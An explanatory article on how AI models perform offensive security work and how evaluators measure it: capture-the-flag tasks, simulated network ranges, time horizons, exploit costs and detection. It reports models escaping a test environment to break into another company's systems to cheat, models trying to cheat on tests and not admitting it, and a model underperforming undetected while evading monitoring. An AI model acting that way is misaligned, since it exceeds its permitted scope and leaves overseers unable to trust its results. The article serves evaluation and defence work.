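# AI models and offensive security work: how well they do it, and whether they can do it too well

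## What offensive security work is, and when AI models began to do it

Offensive security is the part of computer security in which people attack software and networks to find their weaknesses. Penetration testers try to break into clients' systems with permission. Exploit developers write programs that use a weakness to gain access. Criminals and foreign intelligence services do closely related work without permission. For most of the field's history, the difficult parts needed a skilled person, but since 2025 large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have done more and more of them. People now argue about how well and how cheaply the models do this work, and what happens when the person instructing them is not a defender.

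### The job

A client pays a penetration tester to find out whether its defences work. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) sets the standard for such tests in government and critical infrastructure. In *CHECK penetration testing*, the NCSC defines a penetration test as an attempt to breach some or all of a system's security "using the same tools and techniques as an adversary might". It compares the test to a health check that finds high blood pressure in time to treat it.

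Under GOV.UK's guidance, *Penetration testing*, a British government team that commissions an outside penetration test must first agree with its security and legal staff when the test will happen, whether it should cover people as well as machines, and whether any supplier involved has given permission. The tester then maps the system, checks it for publicly known flaws, works out which ones an attacker could use, and exploits some of them where appropriate. At the end, the client gets a report with proposed fixes. The UK government's skill profile for the job, also called *Penetration testing*, covers all of this. The profile for the most senior grade, *Security (Penetration) Testing Principal*, adds the task of explaining to management what a flaw could do to the business.

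Much of the skill is in working out which flaws matter. Automated scanners produce long lists of possible weaknesses, many of which cannot be exploited. An exploit developer shows that a flaw matters by building a working attack. Few people can do this for well-made software, and prices have reflected that. NCSC's *Common cyber attacks* (2016) reports that newly discovered, still secret flaws sold for hundreds of thousands of pounds. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, argues in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that many flaws go unnoticed for years because so few people have the skill to find and exploit them, and that AI is now removing this scarcity.

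### Flaws, exploits and patches

Suppose a software mistake in a medical clinic's booking website lets one patient open another patient's file. The mistake is a **vulnerability**, a flaw in software or its setup that lets a person do what the system should forbid. An **exploit** is the program or sequence of actions that uses the mistake to open the other file. If the company that makes the booking software does not know about the mistake, no fix exists, and the mistake is called a **zero-day** because the company has had zero days to fix it.

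Now someone reports the mistake, and the company sends a correction to the code, called a **patch**, to every clinic that uses the software. Once the flaw is public, it stops being a zero-day and becomes a **known vulnerability**, or N-day, according to TechTarget's *zero-day vulnerability*. The NCSC observed in 2016 that zero-days tend to be used by more capable attackers, but that once a flaw is public, others quickly turn it into reusable tools that take little skill to operate, sometimes within days. A clinic that has not installed the patch may therefore face more attackers after the announcement than before it.

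Organizations define "zero-day" differently, which matters when AI companies publish counts. In its glossary entry *Zero-Day Attack*, the US standards agency NIST applies the term to an attack that uses a previously unknown vulnerability. TechTarget reserves it for flaws that attackers exploit before the maker can patch them. Anthropic uses it for any flaw that the software's developers did not know about, whether or not anyone has exploited it. So when Anthropic reports that a model has found thousands of zero-days, it is counting discovered flaws, most of which may never have harmed anyone.

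A **hardened target** is a system with up-to-date patches and the protections of a well-run real deployment. At the clinic, this would mean that software monitors each computer for signs of intrusion, someone responds to its alerts, and getting into the booking site does not also give access to the medical records. Many real systems fall well short of this standard. Besides coding mistakes, the NCSC lists weaknesses such as useful features that attackers can misuse and human error, such as an administrator never changing a default password.

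An **AI agent** is a language model that can act as well as write. Software around the model, called scaffolding, lets it run commands, open web pages or read files. The scaffolding then feeds the model the results and prompts it for the next step, repeating this until the model reaches the goal or uses up its budget. Hacking follows a similar cycle, which Irregular, a company that tests the security skills of AI models, describes in *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* as observing, forming a hypothesis and testing it. Agents have difficulty sustaining this cycle for thousands of steps without losing track of the network or getting stuck at a dead end.

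### From a flaw to stolen data

A single flaw rarely gives attackers everything they want. The NCSC divides an attack into four stages. In the survey stage, attackers gather information about the target and look for weaknesses. In the delivery stage, they get into a position to exploit a weakness. In the breach stage, they exploit it and gain some access that the owner never granted. In the last stage, which the NCSC calls "affect", they do what they set out to do.

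Tests of AI models tend to divide the work a little differently, because a model may be better at some skills than others. Finding a flaw means reading code or probing a running system until something looks wrong. Building an exploit means turning the suspected flaw into reliable access, which is often much harder. A third skill is moving from one machine to another across a network, which MITRE, an American non-profit that catalogues attackers' behaviour, calls *Lateral Movement*. The clinic's booking site probably holds names and appointment times, while the medical records are on another machine, so an attacker who controls the site still has to find that machine and get into it. Taking over an administrator's account helps a great deal, since administrators can reach most systems. Taking data is a common last step, though some attackers redirect payments or shut down the victim's systems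 instead.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, describes real attacks as chains of dozens of steps across several machines and parts of a network, which take human experts anywhere from many hours to weeks. Someone who does the first step well but cannot do the tenth does not get the records. The same is true of a model, unless a person takes over the steps it cannot do.

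In July 2026 a group of models went through most of the sequence on their own. OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that models undergoing an internal security test had escaped their isolated environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. People had set the models' task, but nobody had asked them to break into Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's preliminary account, as summarised in the think tank CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, the models exploited a zero-day, gained higher privileges, moved across systems and obtained information that helped them cheat on the test.

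### Dual use

A tester the clinic has hired and a thief who wants its patient records both start by looking for the mistake in the booking software. Both need to check that the mistake is real, and both may build an exploit to do so. Then the tester writes a report, while the thief copies the files. Before that, they differ only in permission and purpose, and a request typed into a chatbot may not reveal either. People in the field call this kind of ability dual use. When Anthropic launched its June 2026 models, it conceded that the same queries can be beneficial from a security professional and dangerous from someone else.

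Attackers were using tools designed for penetration testers before capable AI models existed. The NCSC pointed out a decade ago that they do so because these tools scan for publicly known flaws and are easy to get. A capable model supplies more of the expert's judgement along with the tool.

Still, the two jobs do not overlap completely. An attacker needs only one way in, has to avoid notice, and has no backlog of flaws to fix. A defender has to deal with every serious flaw, which means finding it, confirming it, telling the maker in confidence, writing the patch and getting users to install it. Anthropic is optimistic that the same abilities will favour defenders in the end, and AISI also expects large improvements in defence. But in a follow-up post of 22 May, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic reported that it and about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand serious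 vulnerabilities, and that checking, disclosing and patching them had become the slow part.

### When models began to do the work

AISI has tested models on security tasks since 2023, and it grades the tasks by the experience a person would need. An apprentice-level task requires less than a year of experience, and an expert-level task typically requires ten years or more. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models in 2023 had reached the apprentice level but were not reliable at it. In April 2026, AISI judged that the best models of two years earlier could barely complete beginner-level tasks. The models that Irregular tested in 2024 also routinely failed at foundational skills, such as spotting simple flaws in web applications.

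AI models became capable of harder offensive security work in 2025. No model completed any of AISI's expert-level tasks before April of that year. Models made almost no progress on Irregular's hardest challenges until the middle of the year, but had improved sharply by late autumn. Irregular keeps those challenges private, so the models are unlikely to have seen the answers in training, which makes the improvement stronger evidence than a similar one on a public test. The company attributes it to several factors, including better reasoning, training data and scaffolding. By then, attackers had also used models in real intrusions. In a campaign known as GTG-1002, a skilled team used a model for much of the technical work, while people chose the targets, made the key decisions and checked the model's output, which was sometimes wrong. Irregular concluded that models could not yet carry out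 fully autonomous intrusions, but warned against relying on that limitation.

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that the company said could surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Its discoveries included a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security; the maintainers have since patched it. AISI found that the model could carry out multi-step attacks on vulnerable simulated networks when told to and given network access. Those networks had no active defenders, so AISI could not say how the model would do against a well-defended one. Anthropic gave access only to selected organisations.

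In June Anthropic followed with Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two names for the same underlying model. It put Fable 5 on general sale with safeguards that block security work, and released Mythos 5, with those safeguards lifted, to a small group of defenders and infrastructure providers at less than half the price of Mythos Preview. Ruberry (2026) reported in *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* that OpenAI began a phased release of the model on 3 September. It was the company's first model with a "Critical" rating for cybersecurity, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI welcomes the "AGI era" with GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

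All of these models are closed, meaning that users reach them through the developer's servers and the developer can refuse a request or cut off an account. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, and anyone can download, run and alter the model. Open-weight models lagged behind closed ones by four to seven months in July 2026, down from six to ten through most of 2025, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The best open-weight model that summer, Kimi K3 from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, trailed the leading American models by a wide margin in a joint British and American evaluation, which The Decoder covered in *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

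Moonshot released a successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in October and published its weights in November. On 8 December, AISI reported in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that Kimi K3.1 Pro was the first open-weight model to match Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks. It still trails the best closed models. Martin (2026) noted in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* that GPT-6 Astra had already broken into AISI's hardest network, which neither Kimi K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 could do. The delay between closed and open-weight models has therefore stayed about the same. But five months after Anthropic had reserved this level of ability for a small group in June, anyone could download it in weights that cannot be recalled.

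These dates raise three questions. The first is how to measure the ability, given that a test that every model failed in early 2025 may be of very little use for measuring the models of late 2026. The second is how the ability leads to harm. CSIS argues that an impressive skill becomes dangerous only when it removes an obstacle that was holding somebody back, so the answer will differ between a novice, a criminal gang and a state that already employs exploit developers. The third is what to do about the ability, both in models whose makers can still decide who uses them and in models already on other people's computers.

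## Testing whether a model can do the work

The most direct way to test whether a model can hack is to give it a system to break into. In a **capture-the-flag task**, testers hide a string of letters and numbers, called the flag, inside a simulated system that contains a weakness. To pass, the model must find the weakness, exploit it to reach the flag, and submit the correct string.

People competed at capture-the-flag before anyone used it to test models. Reworr, Petrov and Volkov (2025) entered OpenAI's GPT-5 in elite competitions. In one of the year's hardest, it came 25th, ahead of 93% of the human entrants and one place behind the team ranked third in the world. That result is easy to understand, but the tasks change from one competition to the next. To compare this year's model with last year's, testers need the same tasks under the same conditions.

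### Tasks, attempts and budgets

AISI has a private set of 96 capture-the-flag tasks and uses 70 of them to compare new models with old ones. Eighteen of the 70 require a technical background, such as a data analyst's, but little knowledge of security. Another 25 require roughly one to three years of security experience, 19 require three to ten years, and eight require ten years or more. The tasks cover several skills, including attacking web applications and reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does without seeing its source code.

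Each task has a scope, like a penetration test. The model may attack the target but not the software that runs the test. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* also counts searching the internet for the solution as cheating.

Testers also limit how long the model may work. They often set this limit in tokens, the fragments of text, many shorter than a word, that a language model reads and writes. In its comparison of open-weight and closed models, AISI allowed five attempts at each task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. For its harder tasks, it has allowed up to 50 million.

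Testers need to run each task several times because a model may fail at a task that it solved an hour earlier. They can then report the average success rate or pass@k, which *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* defines as the proportion of tasks that a model solved at least once in k attempts. If a model has a 30% chance of solving a task on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in five attempts is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. Testers could therefore report the same model's score as 30% or 83%. The gap is smaller for a model that rarely fails. On SRE-Bench, a test of reverse engineering, GPT-6 Astra solved 88% of tasks at the first attempt and 99.2% within four, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*.

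AISI's best-known figure for Mythos Preview is an average across attempts, which is the more demanding kind of score. In April 2026, the model succeeded on 73% of its attempts at expert-level tasks, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt.

### Attacks with many steps

Even an expert-level capture-the-flag task tests skills in isolation. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* describes models that perform well on individual tasks but fail when they have to put those tasks in order, choose between routes and recover from their mistakes. AISI built two **cyber ranges** to test the whole sequence. These are simulated networks where a model can attempt a long attack without hurting anyone.

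The first range, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network with about 20 machines in four separate sections. The model has to steal sensitive data from a protected internal database. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes how the model uses a standard set of security tools, provided through scaffolding, to scout the network, exploit flaws, steal credentials and move between machines. The attack has 32 steps, grouped into nine milestones, so a model that never reaches the database still gets a score for how far it went. A long attack produces more text than a model can take in at once, so the scaffolding condenses the earlier part of the record along the way. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

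Mythos Preview was the first model to finish "The Last Ones", succeeding in three of ten attempts, each limited to 100 million tokens. It averaged 22 steps across all ten, against 16 for the next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It could not finish AISI's other range, "Cooling Tower", which Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system.

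AISI then received a later version of Mythos Preview. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, reports that this version finished "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts and "Cooling Tower" in three of ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished "The Last Ones" in three of ten. AISI pointed out that a developer can noticeably change a model's abilities without releasing a new model, so a test result applies to the version tested and may not hold for the next.

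Ten attempts are enough to show that a model can finish a range, but too few to rank the models that do. Three successes in ten could come from a true success rate of about 7% to 65%, and six in ten from a rate of about 26% to 88%. So on "The Last Ones" alone, the later Mythos Preview might have been no better than the earlier one or GPT-5.5. But it also finished "Cooling Tower", which no model had done before, and this suggests it had improved.

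Both ranges lacked active defenders and the defensive software that a company often has, and the model was not penalized for actions that would have set off alarms. AISI therefore limited its April conclusion to small company networks that are weakly defended and vulnerable, and that the attacker already has access to.

The missing alarms also affect what a success rate of three in ten means. On a range, a failed attempt uses only tokens, so the model can keep trying, and one that succeeds 30% of the time has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. In a company, a competent security team may notice the first failed attempt and close the way in, so the attacker may not get nine more. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* recommends including active defenders in this kind of evaluation, and AISI is now working on ranges that have them.

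### How tests wear out

A test has reached **saturation** when the best models score so high that their scores no longer distinguish them. By May 2026, AISI's capture-the-flag tasks were close to saturation. Six of the tasks would take a human expert at least eight hours each, by AISI's timings and estimates. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, even with the low limit of 2.5 million tokens. GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt, and the sixth as well once AISI removed the limit. AISI had no tasks longer than these, so it could not find out where the two models would start to fail.

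The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document OpenAI published with the model in September, lists the company's internal capture-the-flag set and CVE-Bench among the tests it has retired because of saturation. CVE-Bench is a public benchmark of known vulnerabilities in web applications. In its original evaluation, the best agents could exploit at most 13% of them. OpenAI had used both tests to judge whether a model had reached "High", the level below "Critical" on its scale of cyber risk.

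Some people in the industry think public tests stopped being useful earlier. David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, said in Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) that the company's agents had beaten every public security benchmark within four weeks, with extra training and human expertise. By late 2025, Armadin considered these benchmarks "totally saturated". Slater has a commercial interest, since Armadin sells AI-driven attack testing, but AISI's and OpenAI's experience supports his general point. Axios also quotes Stanford's 2026 AI Index, which warns that "evaluations intended to be challenging for years are saturated in months."

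*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026), a benchmark that lasted less than four months, tested models on 41 known vulnerabilities in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. V8 is a difficult target with many layers of protection, and Google offers $10,000 to the first researcher who submits a working exploit for any one of these flaws. Lee and Brumley gave each model the vulnerable source code, a short description of the flaw, the patch that fixed it and ordinary developers' tools, but no example of an attack. The model had up to 300 turns, each a round of reasoning followed by one action. They limited turns instead of money or time because prices and speeds differ so much between providers.

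Lee and Brumley also designed the benchmark to set a stricter standard for success. Several earlier tests passed any model that crashed the program, although crashing a program is much easier than taking control of it. Lee and Brumley divided the work into 16 capabilities, from reaching the faulty code to running code of the attacker's choice. A program checks each capability against a copy of V8 that the model cannot alter, using random values so that the model cannot pass by guessing or claiming success.

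In May, the eight publicly available models tested reached the faulty code for nearly every flaw and often caused a crash. Only GPT-5.5 gained full control, and only for one flaw. Mythos Preview, which was not public, gained full control for 18 of the 41 flaws. In September, OpenAI reported a score of 100% for GPT-6 Astra, even at the lowest reasoning effort tested. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, uses the word "saturates". OpenAI gave full credit for a flaw if any one of five attempts gained full control, so Astra may not succeed on every attempt.

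The result also doesn't mean that Astra worked everything out for itself. OpenAI warns that **contamination** may have inflated the result. A test is contaminated when the model has seen the test material, or something close to it, during training. The flaws in ExploitBench are public, so a model trained on a large part of the internet may have read about them. In one case, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different old flaw from memory and used that one to gain control.

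To reduce this problem, OpenAI made a new version of the test from flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ends. In noze's table of OpenAI's figures, Astra scores 39% on the new version and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scores 11.5%. Contamination probably does not explain the whole drop from 100% to 39%. The newer flaws may be harder, and OpenAI describes the new result as a rate of gaining full control, which may be a stricter measure than the best of five attempts. Still, the 39% is better evidence of skill than the 100%, because only the older flaws could have been in Astra's training data. Astra also found two zero-days during the new test and used them in its exploits.

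Evaluators usually protect against contamination by keeping their tests secret. Irregular builds new scenarios modelled on real incidents and never releases them. SRE-Bench uses 19 privately developed programs. However, outsiders cannot easily check a secret test for mistakes, and secrecy does not prevent saturation, as AISI found with its private tasks.

### What a failure leaves open

A model that reaches the flag by its own skill has the ability, at least against that kind of target. A failure is weaker evidence, because the model may lack the ability or something else may have gone wrong. Much of the disagreement about what models "cannot do" comes from treating successes and failures as equally good evidence.

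Even a pass needs checking, because the model may have cheated. AISI looked for cheating in its security tests and found that every model it examined had tried it at least some of the time. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives rates from 7.8% of runs for Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. The models did not reliably admit to cheating when asked. AISI reviews the records of its tests by hand before it publishes results, and to the best of its knowledge no successful cheating has inflated them. According to AISI, cheating did significantly affect the evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, a non-profit that also evaluates models.

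The best-documented reason for a misleading failure is that the tester stopped the model too early. In March 2026, AISI and Irregular gave recent models far larger token budgets than testers normally allow. The models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens, according to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. In AISI's illustration, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million.

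A low token limit affects the longest tasks most, and those are often the tasks that matter most for judging danger. No model that AISI tested could finish "The Last Ones" with fewer than 30 million tokens, so a tester who stopped every run at 10 million would have wrongly concluded that none of them could complete the attack. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates that raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increases the length of the tasks that the best models complete 80% of the time from roughly two hours of human work to 14. Newer models also gain more from a large budget than older ones do, so a fixed limit hides more ability with each generation. AISI recommends that testers publish a curve of success against budget instead of one number. If the curve is still rising at the largest budget tested, the score is a lower bound on what the model can do.

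Testers do not always have the time or money to follow this advice. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), some complained that developers now give them days with a new model instead of weeks, and that the computation for larger tests is becoming too expensive.

Poor tooling can also lower a model's performance. On ExploitBench, GPT-5.5 gained full control with one flaw, and only when it worked through OpenAI's own coding software. In the plain set-up that Lee and Brumley used for every model, it fell just short of full control. Coaching the models partway through helped some and hurt others. AISI acknowledges that its simple scaffolding lowers scores, and OpenAI calls its evaluations a lower bound because better prompts, further training or different scaffolding might reveal more capability.

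Models sometimes refuse tasks they have the skill to do. DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, occasionally refused AISI's tasks, and AISI would have underestimated its skill if it had counted those refusals as failures. On one of OpenAI's biology tests, Astra scored 63% as measured and 90% when OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer. Astra might have got some of those questions wrong, so its true skill could be anywhere between the two figures. A model may also underperform on purpose, and OpenAI found that Astra could do so without detection when instructed to evade monitoring.

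A model can also fail because the test is broken. AISI once misconfigured a task so that no model could have solved it. More often the task works but the reason for the failure is unclear. When a model stalls halfway through a range, the score doesn't show whether it lacked the skill for the next step or lost track of a long plan. The April version of Mythos Preview failed "Cooling Tower", which includes industrial equipment, because it got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part of the network. AISI therefore learned very little about how well it could attack industrial systems.

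### Why testers still ask "can it?"

Despite these limitations, people still rely on pass-or-fail tests, partly because the results are clear. An automatic check can determine whether the model retrieved the flag. Judging an attack's sophistication requires an expert or another AI model, and either may be mistaken.

Pass-or-fail tests are also useful for comparing models, if the conditions stay fixed. AISI keeps its limit of 2.5 million tokens for this reason, although it knows that the limit makes models look weaker than they are. It estimated how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones by giving both the same tasks with the same limit. Averages are more reliable than single tasks for such comparisons. Newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30% of tasks, depending on the set, so one failure by a new model doesn't show that progress has stopped.

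A clear result can also trigger a rule. A company can promise in advance to add protections once a model does a particular thing, and outsiders can check whether the model has done it. OpenAI's definition of its Critical level, for instance, refers to what a model can do without human intervention. It is much harder to write such a promise around a vague standard, such as a model becoming good at hacking.

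The most important argument is that an attacker may need only one success, so a low average success rate can be falsely reassuring. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of breaking into a clinic like the one with the faulty booking website. An attacker who sets it on twenty similar clinics has about a 64% chance of getting into at least one, if the attempts are independent. A working exploit is more useful to the attacker than a single break-in, because it can be reused on every unpatched system.

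This argument is strongest for finding flaws and building exploits, because an attacker can do that work on a private copy of the software, where a hundred failures go unnoticed. It is weaker for moving through a live network, where each failure may warn the defenders. Once several models have passed the same test, another pass adds little information. By May 2026 AISI had established that models from two companies could carry out its 32-step attack on an undefended network, but ten attempts each were too few to show which did it more reliably.

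## Measuring how well a model does the work

Two models that can both break into a network may still differ greatly in how often they succeed, how much they cost to run, which protections they can defeat, and whether they set off alarms. Testers have begun to measure these differences because several models now pass the tests that used to separate them.

### How long a task the model can handle

One widely used measure, the **time horizon**, expresses a model's skill in hours of human work. Testers estimate how long each task would take a human expert, run the model on the tasks, and calculate how its success rate falls as the tasks get longer. The time horizon is the task length at which that rate drops to a chosen level, usually 50% or 80%. METR uses the method for software engineering, and AISI has applied it to its private security tasks.

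AISI estimated that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, limited to 2.5 million tokens per task, would succeed 80% of the time at security tasks that take a human expert 16 minutes. This 16-minute time horizon measures how long the tasks take the expert, and the model may need more or less time. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a study of how coding agents affect the software business, also warns that a time horizon is not the time an agent can work unattended.

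AISI estimates how quickly the horizon doubles by fitting an exponential curve to the horizons of the best models at each date. Its estimate was eight months in November 2025, but by February 2026 it had cut this to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024. The horizon would take more than three years to grow from 16 minutes to an eight-hour working day at the slower rate, and just under two years at the faster one. In April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had horizons well above both curves. A month later, AISI could not yet tell whether they were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

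Other estimates also put the recent doubling time at between four and six months. Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, ran a study with ten professional security experts. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, it found a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024. The strongest models it reported on, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, had a 50% horizon of about three hours. For software engineering, AISI calculates from METR's data that the 80% horizon has doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024. These studies share a method, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent measurements would be.

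The method works worst for the strongest models. AISI's longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. If a model solves nearly all the tasks, its horizon lies beyond the range they cover. Without the token limit, success rates are so high that AISI cannot calculate a horizon. *The Customer Is the Builder* handles the same problem in METR's data by excluding every model whose 50% horizon exceeds 16 hours. AISI also found that raising the token limit changes how fast the best models appear to improve.

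The curve also rests on only a few models, though leaving out any one of them only moves the February estimate to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. A more basic problem is that a task's length is not the same as its difficulty. Models struggle with some tasks that people do quickly, and they easily complete others that people find hard.

### How often it succeeds

An average success rate can hide large differences between one run and the next. *AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested six AI systems three times each on 15 web applications containing 110 flaws, and on eight simulated company networks with 156 machines. GPT-5.5, the best of the six, found 16% of the web flaws in an average run and 28% at least once over three runs. Of the 31 flaws it found in total, 14 turned up in only one run. On the company networks, it completed 32% of the tasks in an average run and 44% at least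 once.

Most failures on the web applications came from not exploring far enough. GPT-5.5 found 35% of the flaws two steps from the start page, but only 11% of those six steps away. When Liu and colleagues gave it concrete hints, such as which pages had flaws and of what type, its average rose from 16% to 33% on the web applications and from 32% to 46% on the networks. A person who can supply such hints can therefore get considerably better results from the same model.

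Irregular's CyScenarioBench tests similar skills in ten long scenarios. Irregular says the simulated organisations have monitoring tools that respond to an attacker's actions, and simulated employees who are more or less wary of manipulation. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares that model with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra succeeded at least once in nine of the ten scenarios, up from six for Sol, and its average success rate was 59%, up from 27%.

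Several attempts are only useful if somebody can tell which one worked. Spence, Assaderaghi and colleagues (2026), in *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity*, found this to be an obstacle in reverse engineering when they built SRE-Bench. They compiled its 19 private programs into 262 versions, many with added protections against analysis, and set six tasks for each. A model must complete all six to fully solve a version. Astra scored 99.2% within four attempts, compared with 68.7% for Sol, but Spence and colleagues report that picking the right answer from the candidates is still a significant challenge. An exploit developer can test an exploit on a copy of the software. Someone who wants to know what an unfamiliar program does may have no such check, in which case the success rate on a single attempt is the better guide.

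Those scores come from tests inside OpenAI, with safeguards off and no spending limit. In the standard public set-up, Sol fully solved only 31.5% of the versions it was graded on, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 solved 26.9%. The two set-ups differ in several ways, so the gap does not show how much the safeguards alone lowered the scores.

### What each success costs

The measured cost of an exploit can differ by a factor of ten depending on whether failed attempts are counted. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) gave models 898 known vulnerabilities in everyday programs, Google's V8 and the Linux kernel. For each one, the model received an input that triggers the flaw and had two hours to turn it into a working exploit. GPT-5.5 succeeded 120 times, at an average of $23 per successful run. But an attacker also pays for the failed runs, and across the whole set GPT-5.5 cost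 about $35 per task. That is roughly $31,000 in total, or about $259 per success.

By the same calculation, its predecessor GPT-5.4 cost about $423 per success. This was more than the newer model cost, even though each GPT-5.4 run was cheaper, at about $25, because only 54 of the runs succeeded.

ExploitBench shows the same pattern in a more extreme form. In Lee and Brumley's tests, an average attempt cost 77 cents with MiniMax M2.7, a Chinese model, and $204 with Mythos Preview. MiniMax M2.7 never gained full control. Mythos Preview had three attempts at each of 41 flaws and fully exploited 18, at a cost of about $1,400 per exploited flaw. Google's reward for such an exploit is about seven times as much, although a reward is only a rough guide to what an expert's time costs. The cost also depends on the software around the model. GPT-5.5's average attempt cost $51 in the plain set-up and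 $10 in OpenAI's own coding software.

Irregular estimated that a successful solution from Astra cost about a third as much as one from Sol, according to OpenAI. The estimate assumes the same price per token for both models, so the difference comes from Astra using fewer tokens. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra used about a quarter as many output tokens as Sol over four attempts on SRE-Bench. In those tests, it also used far fewer on the vulnerabilities disclosed after its training data ends, and it gained full control much more often.

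Extra time helps some models much more than others. When Wang and colleagues extended the time limit from two hours to six, Claude Opus 4.6 gained almost nothing, because it had made nearly all of its 15 or so exploits in the first half hour. Mythos Preview was still producing new exploits well after the second hour. An attacker with money to spend therefore has more reason to keep the stronger model running.

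Protections that no longer stop a model may still make its work more expensive. The protections in SRE-Bench cut Sol's average score from 4.7 to 2.5 tasks out of six. They hardly changed Astra's score, but its cost per point rose to 1.5 times as much. For weaker models, the cost per point rose by up to 35 times.

### How well protected a target it can defeat

A model that can exploit a flaw in a laboratory copy of a program may fail when the program's normal defences are on. Wang and colleagues ran their main test with standard defences off, then repeated every successful task with them on. The defences stopped most of the attacks. Mythos Preview fell from 157 successes to 45, GPT-5.5 from 120 to 21, and GPT-5.4 from 54 to three, while the other models had none left. Mythos Preview had about 30% more successes than GPT-5.5 with the defences off, but more than twice as many with them on.

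Irregular's *FrontierCyber* describes a benchmark designed around real targets, including phones, databases and browsers. Nobody plants a flaw or tells the model where to look. The model gets a fixed starting point and a goal, such as reading a protected file, and proves success by retrieving a hidden value. Before any model attempts a challenge, Irregular predicts its difficulty from factors such as how complex the target's code is, how strong its protections are and how closely experts have already examined it.

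The table gives Irregular's results for Astra and Sol, including its shorter "Atomic" challenges, which test single skills.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, all 226 challenges | 34 solved | 86 solved |
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite (seven challenges) | none | none |
| CyScenarioBench, average success | 27% | 59% |
| Atomic: simulated network attacks | 94% | 100% |
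| Atomic: finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Atomic: evasion | 51% | 52% |

Astra clearly improved on Sol, but the difficulty bands may not be accurate. Sol did about equally well on Easy, Medium and Hard challenges, and Astra did better on Hard than on Medium. If the bands measured difficulty accurately, scores should fall as the challenges get harder. Irregular acknowledges that a single prediction can be wrong and recommends reading the results across the whole set.

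The Elite result also comes from only seven challenges. A model with a 20% chance of solving each one would fail all of them about one time in five. Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets in any of its tests, although OpenAI's own experts reported that Astra broke into a hardened browser and operating system.

Some of Astra's successes were limited. It found a previously unknown flaw in a common browser and ran code of its choice, but Irregular had turned off the browser's sandbox, a barrier that confines the damage from such a flaw. A real attacker would also have needed a way through the sandbox. On an up-to-date phone, Astra found a flaw that let an app with permission only to read text messages change or delete them. That is a real security failure, but much less serious than control over the phone.

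Results can also vary with the kind of software. OpenAI gave Astra 22 challenges based on components like those the company uses internally, and all but one of the flaws were zero-days. Astra solved ten and Sol solved one. Astra succeeded on four of the five environments for running programs, but on only five of the 14 programs for reading files.

### Whether anyone notices

Astra was better than Sol at finding and exploiting flaws, but not at evasion, which here means avoiding detection and getting past security software. Astra solved 20 of the 22 Atomic challenges at least once, and since it never failed in the other two categories, the two it didn't solve must have been evasion tasks. Yet Irregular reports that the best models' average success on the hardest Atomic tasks had jumped to roughly 60% by late autumn 2025.

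Liu and colleagues saw something similar on their simulated networks, some of which had antivirus software or a simulated defender who reacted to suspicious activity. When the antivirus software removed an agent's tools, the agent could often adapt and regain access. But the agents also repeatedly set off honeypots (decoy systems meant to expose intruders) and left warnings in the logs. They spent many steps on machines that got them no further, which an experienced tester would have skipped. Liu and colleagues concluded that current systems are "not yet reliable end-to-end attackers".

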